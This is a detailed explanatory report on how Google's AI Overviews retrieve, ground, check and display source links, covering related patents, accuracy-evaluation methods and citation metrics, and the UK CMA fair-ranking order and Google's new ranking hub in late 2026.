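Staying in Google's AI features allows Google to link to a site but doesn't guarantee a link. Google's attribution page describes four steps between a search and the links in an AI answer. Schwartz quoted the steps in full on the day they appeared. Google doesn't list the ways a page can drop out, so the last column of the table is an inference from what each step does.

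| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How a page can drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results from the index | The query and its ranked results | Snippets from relevant results | It isn't eligible, ranks too low or isn't relevant enough |
| Related searches (optional) | The query | More pages from the index | No related search matches it, or it ranks too low in those that do |
| Grounding and corroboration | Text from the retrieved pages | An answer, and pages that support it | It supports nothing in the answer |
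| Display | The supporting pages | The links that readers see | Google prefers other supporting pages or has no room |

### From ranked results to snippets

For an AI Overview, Google first examines the ranked results "to make sure they're relevant to the user's search query". This check is useful because ranking only puts pages in order, and the top result for a strange query may still be a poor match. But relevant pages can be unreliable, like the satirical article behind the advice to eat rocks. That article was relevant to the question, so this check alone would not have removed it.

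Google then gives the model snippets from these results "as a basis for the overview". If the snippets are short, Google could miss the useful passage on a good page. A long guide to roof repairs might cover moss well near the end, but the model won't get that advice if the snippet comes from the introduction.

Google describes this first step a little differently for Discover, where users don't type a query and the systems look for fresh pages that match their interests. It gives no separate description for AI Mode, but the step may differ there too, because Google said in 2025 that AI Mode used different models and techniques from AI Overviews.

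### Related searches

Google says the model "may also run one or more related searches", a process known as query fan-out, to find pages that address different parts of the question. The word "may" implies that some answers use only the original search.

Google has described fan-out in broader terms for AI Mode. Aleyda Solis' *Google AI Mode's Query Fan-Out Technique* quotes Google as saying that AI Mode divides a question into subtopics and issues "a multitude of queries simultaneously". Google said in its March 2025 paper that these searches cover "multiple data sources" as well as subtopics. Robby Stein, who works on Search at Google, gave Google Finance, flight data and a shopping catalogue of 50 billion products as examples, according to Search Engine Journal. On the November page, Google mentions only the Search index at this step. If an answer takes a price from the shopping catalogue,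 Google may have no web page to credit for it.

Fan-out can also bring in pages that rank low for the original question. DesignRush's *Only 38% of Google AI Overview Citations Come From Top 10 Pages* reports that the search-data company Ahrefs considers this a likely reason the share is so low.

### What Google's patents suggest about fan-out

Google's patents are much more detailed, but they describe methods Google wanted to protect, not necessarily the ones it uses. Schwartz (2023) gave this warning about the best-known of them, *Generative summaries for search results*. According to Search Engine Roundtable, Google applied for that patent in March 2023 and received it six months later.

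The system in this patent finds related searches using records of what people search for. It treats two queries as related if the same device or account often issues both within a short time. Suppose that after searching for "moss on roof", 300 people soon searched for "does moss damage tiles" and four searched for train times. With a threshold of 100, the system would treat only the question about tiles as related. It can also reduce computation by running related searches only when the first results are poor or too similar to one another.

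The system then chooses a few pages from each search, perhaps the top two or three. It can consider a page's rank, how often people click on it, how fresh it is, and a measure of trust based on its author, its site or the links to it. It can also consider the searcher's location and profile. In the patent's example, a search for "history of Louisville" returns different pages, and so produces a different summary, in Louisville, Kentucky, than in Louisville, Colorado.

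Next, the system extracts text from each page. It can look for a passage that shares words with the query, or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings have similar numbers, so a passage about "lichen on slates" might match a query about moss on a roof. If the passages are too long for the model that writes the answer to handle together, another model can summarise them first. Any mistake in the summary could then carry over into the answer.

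Google has also patented ways to create related searches without relying on records of past ones. GSQi, the consultancy of search specialist Glenn Gabe, analysed a patent in which a generative model writes variants of the query. The model can use the person's location, the weather, calendar entries, chat messages and past searches, so two people who type the same words could get different related searches. In a patent on "thematic search", described by Search Engine Journal, the system runs the original query, sorts the results into themes and makes further queries from narrower themes within them. These later queries depend on the first results, so the searches can't all start at the same time.

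A fourth document, "Search with stateful chat", is only an application. PPC Land reported an analysis by Michael King, founder of the agency iPullRank, who thinks the application describes the design of AI Mode. King counts nine steps, in which the system expands the question into synthetic queries and reasons in several stages before it writes an answer. By May 2026, a US patent examiner had issued a final rejection for obviousness, according to IPAuthor's *Prosecution Insights*. A final rejection doesn't always end an application, and it has no bearing on whether Google uses the method.

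If Google takes the related searches from past searches, site owners can look for them with ordinary keyword tools, but if a model writes them, some may be queries that no person has ever typed. Google says "the model" runs the searches, which better fits a model writing them, though it could also be choosing from a list of past queries.

### From the answer to the links

In Google's third step, the model writes the answer from the results it found, then links to pages that support that answer. A page can go unlinked even if the model has read its text. For example, if a page's only distinctive point is that copper strips discourage moss, and the answer doesn't mention copper, Google has nothing to credit the page for.

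Google says its systems "select which supporting links to show" in the fourth step, so a page can support the answer and still get no link. The systems weigh relevance and quality signals from Search ranking against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources. Pages with strong signals therefore have an advantage both when Google retrieves results and when it chooses links, but the preference for diversity can give a lower-ranked page a link. Google might mean diversity of websites, types of source or points of view, and each would favour different pages.

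Layout is a factor on both desktop and mobile, so the same answer could have fewer or different links on a phone. Google lists three link formats: small icons in the text, groups of source cards, and carousels that the reader can expand. A link in a closed carousel is easy to miss. Southern pointed out in *Google AI Overviews Have More Links, But Not All Reach The Web* (September 2026) that some links don't lead to a publisher.

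### One question through all four steps

Suppose someone asks, "Would a heat pump suit a house built in 1900?" The searches, pages and answer in this illustration are imaginary.

1. **Ranked results.** An energy agency's guide to old houses, an installer's advice page and a forum thread pass the relevance check. A builder's page about heat pumps in new flats fails it. A magazine article covers exactly this question, but its owner has used nosnippet, so Google can't give its text to the model.
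2. **Related searches.** The model searches for "radiator size for heat pump", "insulating solid brick walls" and "heat pump running costs compared with gas". Google retrieves a heating engineers' guide, a conservation charity's page and a consumer site's comparison. A university study of running costs is in 40th place, too low for Google to retrieve it.
3. **Grounding and corroboration.** The model writes four sentences from the six remaining pages, and Google identifies the pages that support each one.
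4. **Display.** The layout has room for one link beside each sentence, so Google has to choose between supporting pages.

| Sentence in the answer | Pages that support it | Link shown |
|---|---|---|
| Many old houses can use a heat pump if the installer sizes it for the heat they lose. | Energy agency, installer | Energy agency |
| Some rooms may need larger radiators, because heat pumps usually run with cooler water than boilers. | Installer, heating engineers | Heating engineers |
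| Insulating solid walls saves heat but can trap damp if the builder uses unsuitable materials. | Conservation charity | Conservation charity |
| Running costs depend on energy prices and on how well the installer sets up the system. | Consumer site, forum thread | Consumer site |

The installer's page supports two sentences, more than any other page, but gets no link because for each sentence another page has stronger quality signals. The conservation charity gets a link even though its page never mentions heat pumps and wouldn't rank for the original question. Like the installer, the builder gets no link. It was ruled out at the start, whereas the installer came close, but neither can tell this from the answer.

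### Whether the linked page has to be the source

Google says the model writes from "the web results it found" and links to "the pages that support the information". This wording allows the two sets of pages to differ, though readers may assume they are the same. If the model took the sentence about radiators from the installer's page, the link to the heating engineers' guide would still fit Google's description, because the guide supports the sentence.

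In *Generative summaries for search results*, Google describes two ways to attach links. One tracks sources while the model writes. The system labels the text from each page with a marker such as S1 or S2, and the model repeats the marker beside the part of the summary that the page supports. The linked page is therefore one that the model received, but the model could attach the wrong marker because it produces the markers itself.

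The other method starts from the finished summary:

1. The system selects part of the summary, such as a sentence.
2. It picks a candidate page, which can be one the model used or the result of a new search for that sentence.
3. It compares the embedding of the sentence with that of a passage on the page.
4. If the two are close enough, it adds a link, which can lead directly to the passage. Otherwise it may try another page.

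If the system runs a new search, it can link to a page the model never received. The patent also covers a summary that the model writes without any search results, with links added afterwards. It allows a summary based on search results to include facts the model learned in training.

This second method could miss small factual errors. "The museum opened in 1986" and "The museum opened in 1987" are nearly identical in wording and subject, so their embeddings would probably be close, and a loose threshold would let one count as support for the other. Oumi found this kind of error in the answer about Bob Marley's home, though nobody outside Google can say whether this method produced it.

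There is some evidence that Google also looks for links after retrieving the first results. In its 2025 paper, Google said AI Mode could find more supporting pages "while responses are being generated", and that this "additional step" let it show a wider set of content "associated with the response". "Associated" is looser than "support", and neither word means that the model used the page to write the response.

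Google is more specific about a separate product for businesses that build their own search tools. Google Cloud's *Ricevere riepiloghi delle ricerche*, an Italian version of its documentation, says the references returned with a summary can contain the pieces of text the model used to generate it. Developers can therefore see what the model received, while readers of an AI Overview have only the links.

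A reader can check a fact against any page that supports it, and a page found afterwards may be better than the original source. But the choice of link can decide which publisher gets the visit. If a local newspaper reveals that a bridge will close and a national site repeats the story, Google could write its answer from the newspaper's article and link only to the national site. The reader could still check the answer, but the newspaper would get no credit. The UK order requires reasonable steps to attribute publishers' content accurately, and it's doubtful that linking to someone else's page does that.

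### Links are moving further down

On the day Google published its explanation, new figures suggested that links in AI Overviews were becoming less prominent. David Konitzny of Peec AI, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers, measured where the first inline link appeared. On 21 September, it was in the first third of the answer in 76.8% of AI Overviews. By 20 November the share had fallen to 51.8%, with noticeable drops around 9 October and 30 October.

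Schwartz (2026), in *Google Pushing Links In AI Overviews Further Down The AI-Generated Answer*, called the change "pretty wild" because Google's executives so often say they love links. Rijo (2026), in *Google preannounces a December core update as AI Overview links slide down*, reported the same figures alongside the news of Google's link-selection page and described 24 November as "a day when Google tried to explain itself".

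Konitzny posted the figures on LinkedIn and X, and Schwartz's report includes no sample size, list of searches or country. A fall of 25 percentage points is too large to dismiss if the sample was big and the searches stayed the same, but neither is certain. The two sudden drops look more like the result of changes to Google's design or model than a gradual trend. A change in how Peec AI detects links could also produce this pattern.

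The measure also depends on the answer's length. A link after 40 words is in the first third of a 150-word answer but not of a 90-word one. If Google shortened its answers, the share would fall even if readers reached the first link after the same number of words. The figures don't show whether the total number of links changed or whether people clicked less.

Google says only that it aims to show links "where they're most helpful to people as they explore a topic". This leaves their position to Google's judgement and doesn't commit it to putting them near the top, so the figures don't contradict the new page. The figures are also consistent with Budaraju's announcement in May of more links beside the relevant text, because an AI Overview can have more of those while its first link moves down.

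### How search specialists reacted

Schwartz found Google's page "chock-full of information" and stressed how closely the AI features follow ordinary ranking. Google had begun releasing its November core update, a broad change to its ranking systems, and a couple of days later announced an update of Search to a new model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Schwartz argued that the two updates probably shouldn't overlap if ranking and AI answers are so tightly integrated. A site that lost links that week would struggle to tell which change was responsible.

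Others looked for practical advice. Dobler (2026) told German site owners in *AI Overviews verlinken nur Seiten, die Google mit Textauszug anzeigen darf* that AI Overviews link only to pages that Google is allowed to show with a snippet, and suggested what to check. This is useful for a site that has blocked snippets by accident, but most sites already allow them. Montti (2026) presented the documentation in *Google's New Documentation Shows How AI Search Ranks Web Pages* as a guide to improving a site's chances of being linked. The title overstates what the documentation shows, because Google names the stages at which ranking matters but doesn't explain how it scores a page at any of them. On 3 December, Montti (2026) reported in *Google Updates Guidance On AI SEO With More Actionable Advice* that Google had revised its separate optimisation advice.

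Specialists already knew the general outline. Dan Petrovic of Dejan, a search consultancy, had described the pipeline in the 2023 patent as one "we already know": choose documents, extract their content, have a model write a summary, and link parts of the summary to sources. Google's page is still useful to specialists because it confirms that the working product follows much of this outline, which a patent can't do.

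Shepard's September survey, *Google AI Ranking Factors* (2026), asked more than 130 specialists to rate, from −3 to +3, how much various factors affect whether Google's AI answers show, select or cite a page. The ratings show where the specialists' beliefs differ from Google's account.

| Factor | Average score | Place in Google's four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Google can crawl the page and use its text | +2.20 | Needed before the first step |
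| The page directly answers the question | +2.15 | Relevance check |
| The model already knows the brand or person | +2.08 | None |
| The page has specific facts to cite | +2.07 | Indirectly, as support for the answer |
| The site ranks well for related searches | +1.91 | Related searches |
| The page ranks well for the original search | +1.89 | Ranked results |

On the third factor, Jan-Willem Bobbink, one of the specialists, argued that a brand first has to be considered for the related searches, and that this depends on the model's memory. If someone asks for a good heat pump, a model might search for reviews of the three manufacturers most prominent in its memory, and a fourth would have little chance however well its pages rank. Google's description does not mention this effect or rule it out. The survey records opinions rather than measurements, and many respondents make their living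 advising on the subject. The scores are too close for their order to mean much.

### What Google left out

Google gives no numbers for any of the four steps. It doesn't say how many results it examines, how relevant a page must be, how many related searches the model runs, or how closely a page must match a sentence to count as support. It also doesn't say how far down the rankings it will go for a clearer layout or more varied sources.

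It also doesn't explain individual results. The owner of a page about descaling kettles now knows four points where the page might have dropped out, but not which one applied. If Google never retrieved the page, the owner may need to cover the related questions better. If the page supported the answer but was dropped at the display step, rewriting the text might achieve nothing. Search Console doesn't show which happened, because it counts links that appeared, not pages that Google considered and dropped.

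Google has a fair reason to keep exact thresholds secret. Spammers could use them to make pages that just pass each test. If Google explained every result, spammers could also change a page a little at a time until it got a link. Monthly totals would be harder to abuse. If Google told a site's owner that it had retrieved the site's pages for 5,000 AI answers and linked to them in 400, the owner would at least know that retrieval wasn't the main problem.

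## 24 November 2026: how answers are checked for accuracy

An answer can be wrong even when its sources are good, because the model can misread them or add claims they don't contain. On its attribution page, Google describes automated checks that run before an answer appears and evaluations that measure accuracy across many answers. Schwartz also lists sections on continuous improvements, best practices for accurate attribution, and reporting problems.

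### Checks before an answer appears

Google's systems check the claims in an answer against reliable sources before users see it, according to *Google explique comment il choisit les sources dans AI Overviews* (2026), a report by the French trade site Position Zéro. The sources include web pages, the Knowledge Graph and data feeds of regularly updated information such as share prices.

Google had not publicly described such a check before. Its earlier fixes and the model's training aimed to make mistakes less likely, while checking the claims can catch mistakes the model still makes.

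The check can use sources other than the pages linked in the answer. For example, a data feed might confirm the kick-off time an answer gives for a football match, while the linked club page gives only the date. The answer would pass the check but have poor claim support, because a reader who followed the link couldn't confirm the time.

Google applies stricter quality requirements to sensitive topics. Its examples include subjects that could affect someone's health or finances, and news that few outlets have covered so far. Position Zéro reports that Google's systems are designed to withhold an answer that poses a safety risk, breaks the company's rules or lacks a reliable consensus.

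The consensus rule could help with data voids. If the systems had required several reliable sources to agree, one blog post wouldn't have been enough for them to call Thomas Germain a hot-dog champion. The rule should also prevent answers that treat invented events as real, since no reliable outlet would have reported those events. But in Common Sense Media's tests from May to July, AI Overviews accepted invented events about half the time. Google may have tightened the rule since then, or its systems may not have recognised those questions as sensitive.

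Agreement between sites is also weaker evidence when they copy one another. If three sites check a date independently and each has a 10% chance of getting it wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. If two of them copied the third, that chance is 10%. A system that counts matching pages without checking where their information came from would treat the two cases alike.

Position Zéro's account doesn't define "reliable" or "consensus", or explain what happens to an answer when only one of its claims fails.

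### How automated claim checking works

Most published methods follow roughly the same steps:

1. A model splits the answer into separate claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone. "It takes 40 minutes" becomes "The island ferry takes 40 minutes".
2. The system finds passages relevant to each claim, either in the pages it has already retrieved or through a new search.
3. A model judges whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or leave it open.
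4. The system keeps, rewrites or removes the claim. If too many claims fail, it can withhold the whole answer.

Imagine an answer about a ferry, and a timetable page that reads: "Sailings every day, April to October. Crossing time 40 minutes. Bicycles £3."

| Claim in the answer | Result | What the system could do |
|---|---|---|
| The ferry runs daily from April to October | Supported | Keep it |
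| The crossing takes 40 minutes | Supported | Keep it |
| Bicycles travel free | Contradicted | Change it to "Bicycles cost £3" |
| There is a café on board | Not mentioned | Remove it or look for another source |

Mistakes are possible at every step. For example, an answer may say that dogs can travel if they wear a muzzle. Splitting it carelessly produces the claim "Dogs can travel", which omits the condition. The model that checks the claims may also misread a passage in the same way as the model that wrote the answer, especially if the two are closely related.

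A stricter checker would catch more unsupported claims but also reject more supported ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and a checker rejects 40 of them along with 38 of the 950 supported claims. Removing everything it rejects would cut the share of unsupported claims from 5% to about 1%, but nearly half of the removed claims would be supported.

Google researchers have published several methods of this kind. In *RARR* (2023), Gao, Dai and colleagues searched the web for evidence about finished text, then had a model correct what the evidence contradicted while changing as little else as possible. In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Jerry Wei, Chengrun Yang and colleagues used a model to split long answers into individual facts and check each one with Google searches. The model's verdicts matched those of human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts.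 The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and judged the model correct in 76.

Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, also tests how well models' answers keep to a document. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), Jacovi, Wang and colleagues gave models a document and a request, and three other models judged the answers. An answer passed only if it properly addressed the request and the document supported all of it. The first condition kept models from scoring well by saying almost nothing. In December 2025, Google DeepMind included a revised version in the FACTS Benchmark Suite, which also tests answers from memory, answers found with a search tool, and answers to questions about images.

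Google isn't known to have said that Search uses any of these methods, and they may be too slow for it. AI Overviews in the audit by Xu and colleagues averaged about 13 claims, so a checker that ran three searches per claim would need about 39 searches for one answer.

### Errors the checks can catch and miss

The errors a checker can catch depend on what it compares the answer with. The table applies the general method to several kinds of error, including some from earlier AI Overviews, and assumes that the checker reads its sources correctly.

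| Error | Comparison with the linked page | Comparison with other reliable sources |
|---|---|---|
| The model invents a detail | Catches it | Catches it if they cover the subject |
| The model misreads the page | Catches it | Catches it if they cover the subject |
| The page is satire | Misses it | Catches it if a serious source covers the subject |
| The page is out of date | Misses it | Catches it if another source is newer |
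| The claim is true but the link is wrong | Catches it | Misses it |
| Many sites repeat the same mistake | Misses it | Probably misses it |
| The answer leaves out a vital warning | Misses it | Misses it |

Either comparison should have caught the false answer about Barack Obama's religion. But a checker that only matched words could still have missed it, because the cited chapter mentions the conspiracy theory, so the checker has to assess meaning and context.

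The advice to eat rocks is harder to catch, because a checker might find no source that contradicts it if nobody has written one. To block that answer, the system would have to recognise satire or give no answer when it finds no reliable support.

Omissions are probably the most dangerous errors that the checks can miss. A checker that examines claims one by one would have found no error in the puffball advice of 2024, because edible puffballs do have solid white flesh. The advice was dangerous because it left out the lookalikes that have it too.

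Checking one answer at a time also can't reveal that Google treats similar questions differently. In July 2026, many people compared the answers to two searches, one asking whether it was OK to want only a white doctor and the other whether it was OK to want only a black doctor. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026), Google responded to complaints by blaming the websites it had used as sources. Even if the answers reflected those sites faithfully, Google's systems had chosen the sites and written the answers.

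### Ongoing evaluation

Google also evaluates answers in bulk. Before and after updating a model, it runs automated evaluations to test whether the information the model used and the pages it cited support the claims in its answers. It uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, to measure how accurate the answers are and how well they agree with the sources.

According to Position Zéro, every major change to the generative models in Search goes through offline evaluations and live A/B tests before a wide release. An offline evaluation compares versions without showing the answers to the public. In an A/B test, some users get the new version, others get the old one, and Google compares the results. These tests can show whether people click more links or rephrase their searches less often, but such behaviour is weak evidence of accuracy because users may be satisfied with a wrong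 answer, such as an incorrect opening year for a museum.

Human raters examine samples of answers and their links to check whether the cited pages confirm the text and add useful context. Oumi ran similar checks from outside Google, as did Xu and colleagues, but Google can draw its samples from real searches and see exactly what text the model received.

Sampling measures an overall error rate well. If raters checked 1,000 randomly chosen answers and found errors in 9%, the true rate would probably be within two percentage points of that. But the same sample would almost certainly miss an error that occurs once in 100,000 answers. Google would have to find errors that rare with targeted tests, checks before display or user reports.

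### Citation precision and recall

Researchers often use two numbers to measure how well links support an answer's claims. Citation recall is the share of statements that their links fully support. Citation precision is the share of links that support the statement they are attached to.

Take an imaginary answer with four statements and five links:

| Statement | Links | Links that support it |
|---|---|---|
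| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

The links support two of the four statements, so recall is 50%. Three of the five links support the statements they're attached to, so precision is 60%. If Google removed both links from statement C, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 50%. The answer would contain no misleading links, but readers still couldn't confirm half of it. Adding links indiscriminately may raise recall a little, but it may also make the useful links harder to find among irrelevant ones.

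Liu, Zhang and Liang used both measures in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), before AI Overviews existed. They had people judge answers from four AI search products and found an average recall of 51.5% and precision of 74.5%. The outside tests of AI Overviews in 2026 mostly measured the share of claims that the linked material supported, which is close to recall. They don't show how many of Google's links were useless.

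Google can calculate precision from raters' checks of whether each cited page confirms the text, and its automated evaluations of claims could supply recall. Neither number measures whether an answer is true, since one copied faithfully from an outdated page can score 100% on both.

### Correcting errors and reporting misattribution

In May 2024, Google said it had dealt with bad answers either "through improvements to our algorithms" or by using established processes to remove responses that broke its policies, according to 9to5Google. Removal can be quick, but it deals with only one answer and applies only when that answer breaks a policy. If an AI Overview gives the wrong length for a bridge, Google has to improve the system that produced the mistake, or the source has to change.

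User reports help Google find errors. After AI Overviews launched, Google (2024) wrote that people have "never been shy about pointing out oddities or errors". But users are more likely to report a conspicuous error, such as glue on pizza, than a plausible one, such as a wrong bridge length. The person most likely to notice the wrong length may be the owner of the page that Google cited.

Google's advice to correct factual errors and keep pages current helps when the error comes from the page. Because the model works from snippets, owners can also reduce the risk of misreading by keeping a condition next to the claim it limits. For example, "Entry is free on Sundays" is safer than "Entry is free" with the Sunday condition two paragraphs later.

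The best remedy depends on where the error began:

| What went wrong | What the owner can do |
|---|---|
| The page is wrong or out of date | Correct it and ask Google to crawl it again |
| The page is correct, but Google has an old copy | Ask Google to crawl it again |
| The answer misstates a correct page | Report the answer, and make the passage clearer if it is ambiguous |
| The answer credits the wrong site | Report the answer |
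| The error persists after a report | Consider withdrawing the content from AI answers |

Anyone, including a site owner, can report an inaccurate AI Overview with the thumbs-down button under it. Owners should save the exact search, the date and a screenshot, because the same search can produce a different answer later. For the same reason, a correct answer on a repeat search doesn't necessarily mean that Google has fixed the error.

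### The missing accuracy figure

Google explains in outline how it measures factuality, as the UK order requires. Position Zéro's account of the evaluations includes no accuracy rate, target or error rate, and Google isn't known to have published any of these for AI Overviews or AI Mode. It also leaves out important details of the method, such as how many answers the raters examine, how they choose the searches, and how they score an answer that is mostly right.

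The main argument for publishing an accuracy figure is that only Google can produce a really good one. Google objected that Oumi's questions didn't reflect what people search for, but it could fix that problem by using its records of real searches. Without a figure from Google, outsiders also can't reliably tell whether a new model has made the answers better or worse.

Google's worry about people gaming its systems is a good reason to keep the test questions and the thresholds of the checks secret, but not to withhold an overall accuracy rate. Knowing that 94% of health answers are accurate, for example, would not help a spammer get a false page past the checks.

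The CMA's concern that Google alone would have to publish figures is a better objection. Common definitions for all large AI search services would address it, but the companies would have to agree on them or a regulator would have to impose them.

A single accuracy figure could also mislead. If Google got 98% of 800 easy questions right and 60% of 200 hard ones, its overall accuracy would be 90.4%. If it then stopped answering the hard questions, accuracy would rise to 98%, although none of the remaining answers had improved. That might still be a sensible change, since people would see fewer false answers, but the higher figure would make it look as if the model had improved.

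Google could avoid most of this confusion by publishing separate figures for accuracy and claim support in broad subjects such as health and news, along with the share of searches that get an AI answer. Readers could then see that an answer about a film's release date deserves more trust than one about this morning's news. Google would still choose the searches and score its own answers, so outsiders would need a sample of the scored answers to check whether its raters were too generous.

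## November and December 2026: the ranking hub, advance notice and feedback

A site that drops in ranking can lose links in AI answers as well as visits from the ordinary list. Google's new ranking hub is meant to help site owners understand and prepare for ranking changes. From 17 December 2026, a second UK order, the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement, will oblige Google to provide most of what the hub offers for the results it shows in the UK.

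### What the hub contains

Schwartz described a hub with five parts:

- guides to Google's ranking systems, including older documentation
- a statement of principles for ranking results
- a page on which changes Google announces in advance, and how far in advance
- the status dashboard, where Google posts ranking updates and widespread faults in Search
- a feedback page for reporting problems with a particular update

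The principles are broad. Google says that users come first, that its systems are consistent across all types of result, and that it tests changes rigorously. Its manual for the outside raters who judge search results is more concrete. *Annex 3* (2026), a paper Google sent to the CMA in February, says that the manual runs to more than 180 pages and that its core test is whether a page is accurate, honest, safe and reliable. Raters also score how well a result meets the searcher's needs.

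The dashboard helps site owners match a fall in traffic to the date of an update. By late August, Google had listed two core updates, three spam updates and one Discover update for 2026. Each core update took about 12 days to roll out. The list is far from complete. Google (2023) said it updates Search thousands of times a year, but it announced only ten updates in each of 2021 and 2022. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Announces Search Updates For Transparency, Actionable Updates Get Blog Posts*, Google doesn't announce its smaller core updates either.

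The dashboard gives updates their own hashtags, which site owners include when they report a problem so that engineers can group the reports and look for patterns. If 200 recipe sites reported the same fault after one update, the engineers might find that the systems had stopped reading ingredient lists correctly. Schwartz stressed that the feedback is for finding systemic problems, not for appealing an individual site's ranking. Seyfferth (2026), in *Google nimmt Rückmeldungen zu Ranking-Updates in der Search Console an*, likewise told German site owners that Google accepts the feedback through Search Console but won't make changes for individual URLs.

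Google had tried something similar after its March 2024 core update, with a feedback form that closed at the end of May. Google (2024) warned in the form that it wouldn't use the feedback to change specific sites or queries, and that its teams wouldn't reply. It told the CMA that it might offer such forms after unusually complex updates. With the hub, Google offers a regular channel for feedback instead of an occasional form.

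### What the fair ranking order requires

UK businesses had told the CMA that Google's ranking was neither fair nor transparent, and that the uncertainty held back their investment. The CMA imposed the order on 17 June 2026. Under its *Fair ranking CR notice*, the order covers organic (unpaid) results that Google shows to people in the UK, including pages linked in AI Overviews and AI Mode, but not advertisements. It also covers where ordinary results appear relative to AI answers.

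Google must rank organic results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. It can't take into account whether a publisher advertises with Google, has another contract with it, has opted out of its AI features or has used legal rights against it. It must also judge its own services by the same criteria as equivalent services from other companies. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* give the example of Google's flights module, which Google may fill entirely with its own data but must position on the page by the same criteria as everything else.

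Google is exempt from this equal-treatment rule when it introduces a new search feature, because it needs data to work out where the feature belongs. The exemption lasts only as long as strictly necessary, up to six months. Google wanted it to cover improvements to existing features too, and wanted to be able to extend it just by notifying the CMA. The CMA instead required Google to get approval for either change.

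Google must publish enough information about how it ranks results, and it must give advance notice of "material changes". The order defines two kinds:

- An actionable change is one that publishers can respond to, and it requires at least 30 business days' notice. The CMA's examples include Google's policy against "back button hijacking", in which a site interferes with the browser's back button.
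- A significant and explainable change may shift rankings considerably, and Google can explain it, but publishers have no specific step to take. It requires at least 15 business days' notice.

Google must also let publishers report when a material change harms a UK market in a way that doesn't reflect the change's stated purpose. If at least 50 publishers do so within 30 business days of the end of the rollout, Google must send the details to the CMA. Two newspapers with the same owner count as two publishers.

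Complaints solely about one site's position relative to another fall outside this process. Fifty hotels that each complained about losing a place to a competitor might therefore not count. They would have a better case if they explained how the update had diverted bookings from independent hotels to large booking sites. The CMA's draft would have required Google to investigate such harm itself and publish a report. Google objected that this was the regulator's job, and the CMA agreed.

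The order gives individual publishers more help with manual actions, the penalties that Google's staff impose. Google must respond substantively to reconsideration requests, normally within 14 business days under the CMA's notes. It must also give publishers it has manually removed from its index access to an alternative way to settle the dispute, which it already offers in the EU. Several respondents wanted wider rights of appeal, but the CMA limited this route to manual removals. The order gives no individual right of appeal to a site that falls in the rankings because of an automated update.

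### Google's worry about manipulation

Google argued during the consultation that it already published plenty about ranking, and worried that new duties could force it to reveal information people would use to manipulate results. According to the CMA's final decision, *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google asked for explicit protection for such information and for "proxy signals".

A proxy signal is something Google can measure and uses in place of a quality it can't measure directly. For example, a search engine might use the number of links to a page as a sign of the page's reputation. If the search engine announced that links would soon count for more, some site owners would buy links instead of earning a better reputation.

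The CMA accepted most of this. For a change to its main ranking criteria, Google has to explain the intended outcome but not the signals behind it. It can leave out anything that could help people manipulate results or would undermine the purpose of the change. As under the publisher order, it can also withhold sensitive commercial information if it tells the CMA what it left out and why.

The notes do not require Google to make a similar report when it withholds information to prevent manipulation. This is a weakness because almost any detail about ranking could help someone manipulate it, and unless the CMA asks, it may not learn how often Google relies on this exception.

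The length of notice was also in dispute. The CMA had proposed 30 business days for all material changes. According to the CMA's *Proposed Fair Ranking CR roundtable summary*, businesses called core updates without warning a key concern, and the CMA told them the draft notes indicated 30 business days' notice of those updates. A few respondents wanted three to six months for major changes. Google replied that long delays would deny users improvements and expose them to more spam and malware. It proposed 15 business days for changes that publishers couldn't address with a specific step.

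The CMA adopted the shorter period because it saw little value in extra notice that publishers can't act on. That is reasonable if they can only respond by editing web pages, but a business can also postpone a redesign or set aside money for advertising, and three weeks may be too short for either.

### How the hub matches the order

Google published the hub 23 days before the order takes effect. On its new notice page, Google says that, "in accordance with" the CMA's fair ranking requirement, it gives advance notice of changes that may significantly shift rankings for UK users (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google Preannounces December 2026 Core Update*).

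Google isn't known to have said the same about the rest of the hub, so most of the matches below are inferences. The UK appeal route in the table comes from *Google Documents Advance Notice For Significant Ranking Updates* (Southern, 2026), which reported it as new.

| Duty in the order | Closest match in Google's documentation | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by objective, non-discriminatory criteria | The principle that systems are consistent across all types of result | Inference |
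| Explain ranking, including in AI answers | Guides to ranking systems, the principles and the attribution page | Inference |
| Give notice of material changes | The notice page and the dashboard | Google's own statement |
| Accept feedback on harm to UK markets | The feedback page with hashtags | Inference |
| Offer dispute settlement after manual removal | Probably the new UK appeal route | Inference |

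The match on non-discrimination is the weakest, because a published principle doesn't show how the systems behave. A travel site can't tell from it whether Google favours its own flight results. As with the publisher order, the CMA plans to check this through Google's compliance reports and feedback from other companies, without an independent audit at the start.

The feedback page may also cover less than the order requires. An update can work as Google intended and still harm a market, so a channel for finding faults in Search isn't enough unless Google also accepts reports of such harm.

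During the consultation, Google had offered a public version of its "Fair Wholepage Composition Policy" and an explanation of how it presents results fairly within AI Overviews and AI Mode. The new principles and the attribution page may be the result of that offer.

### The December 2026 core update

Google gave its first advance notice of a core update on 24 November, the same morning the November core update finished. In the dashboard entry, *December 2026 core update* (2026), Google said it would improve how its systems understand and rank relevant content, including for longer and more complex questions. It also promised better personalised results for people who have personalisation turned on. The update will apply in every country and language where Search is available, but Google gave no date beyond "December 2026".

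Rijo noted that Google had told site owners for years that it couldn't announce core updates in advance. Montti (2026) reported in *Google Answers Why Search Updates Aren't Announced Right Away* that Mueller was explaining as recently as August why Google didn't announce updates sooner. Google had announced some policy changes in advance, including the one on back button hijacking, but it began doing so for core updates only about three weeks before a legal deadline.

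The first advance notice caused some confusion. The dashboard treats ranking updates as "incidents" with a start time, and it listed this one as starting at 7:02 am Pacific time on 24 November, even though the update hadn't started. According to Rijo, the dashboard briefly showed it as active, which alarmed some site owners. A Google spokesperson said the update was "not imminent" and that Google would announce the start on the day. The update still hadn't started on 29 November, when Schwartz (2026) wondered how big it would be in *Google Search Ranking Volatility Calm Before The Storm*. Google isn't known to have started it by 5 December.

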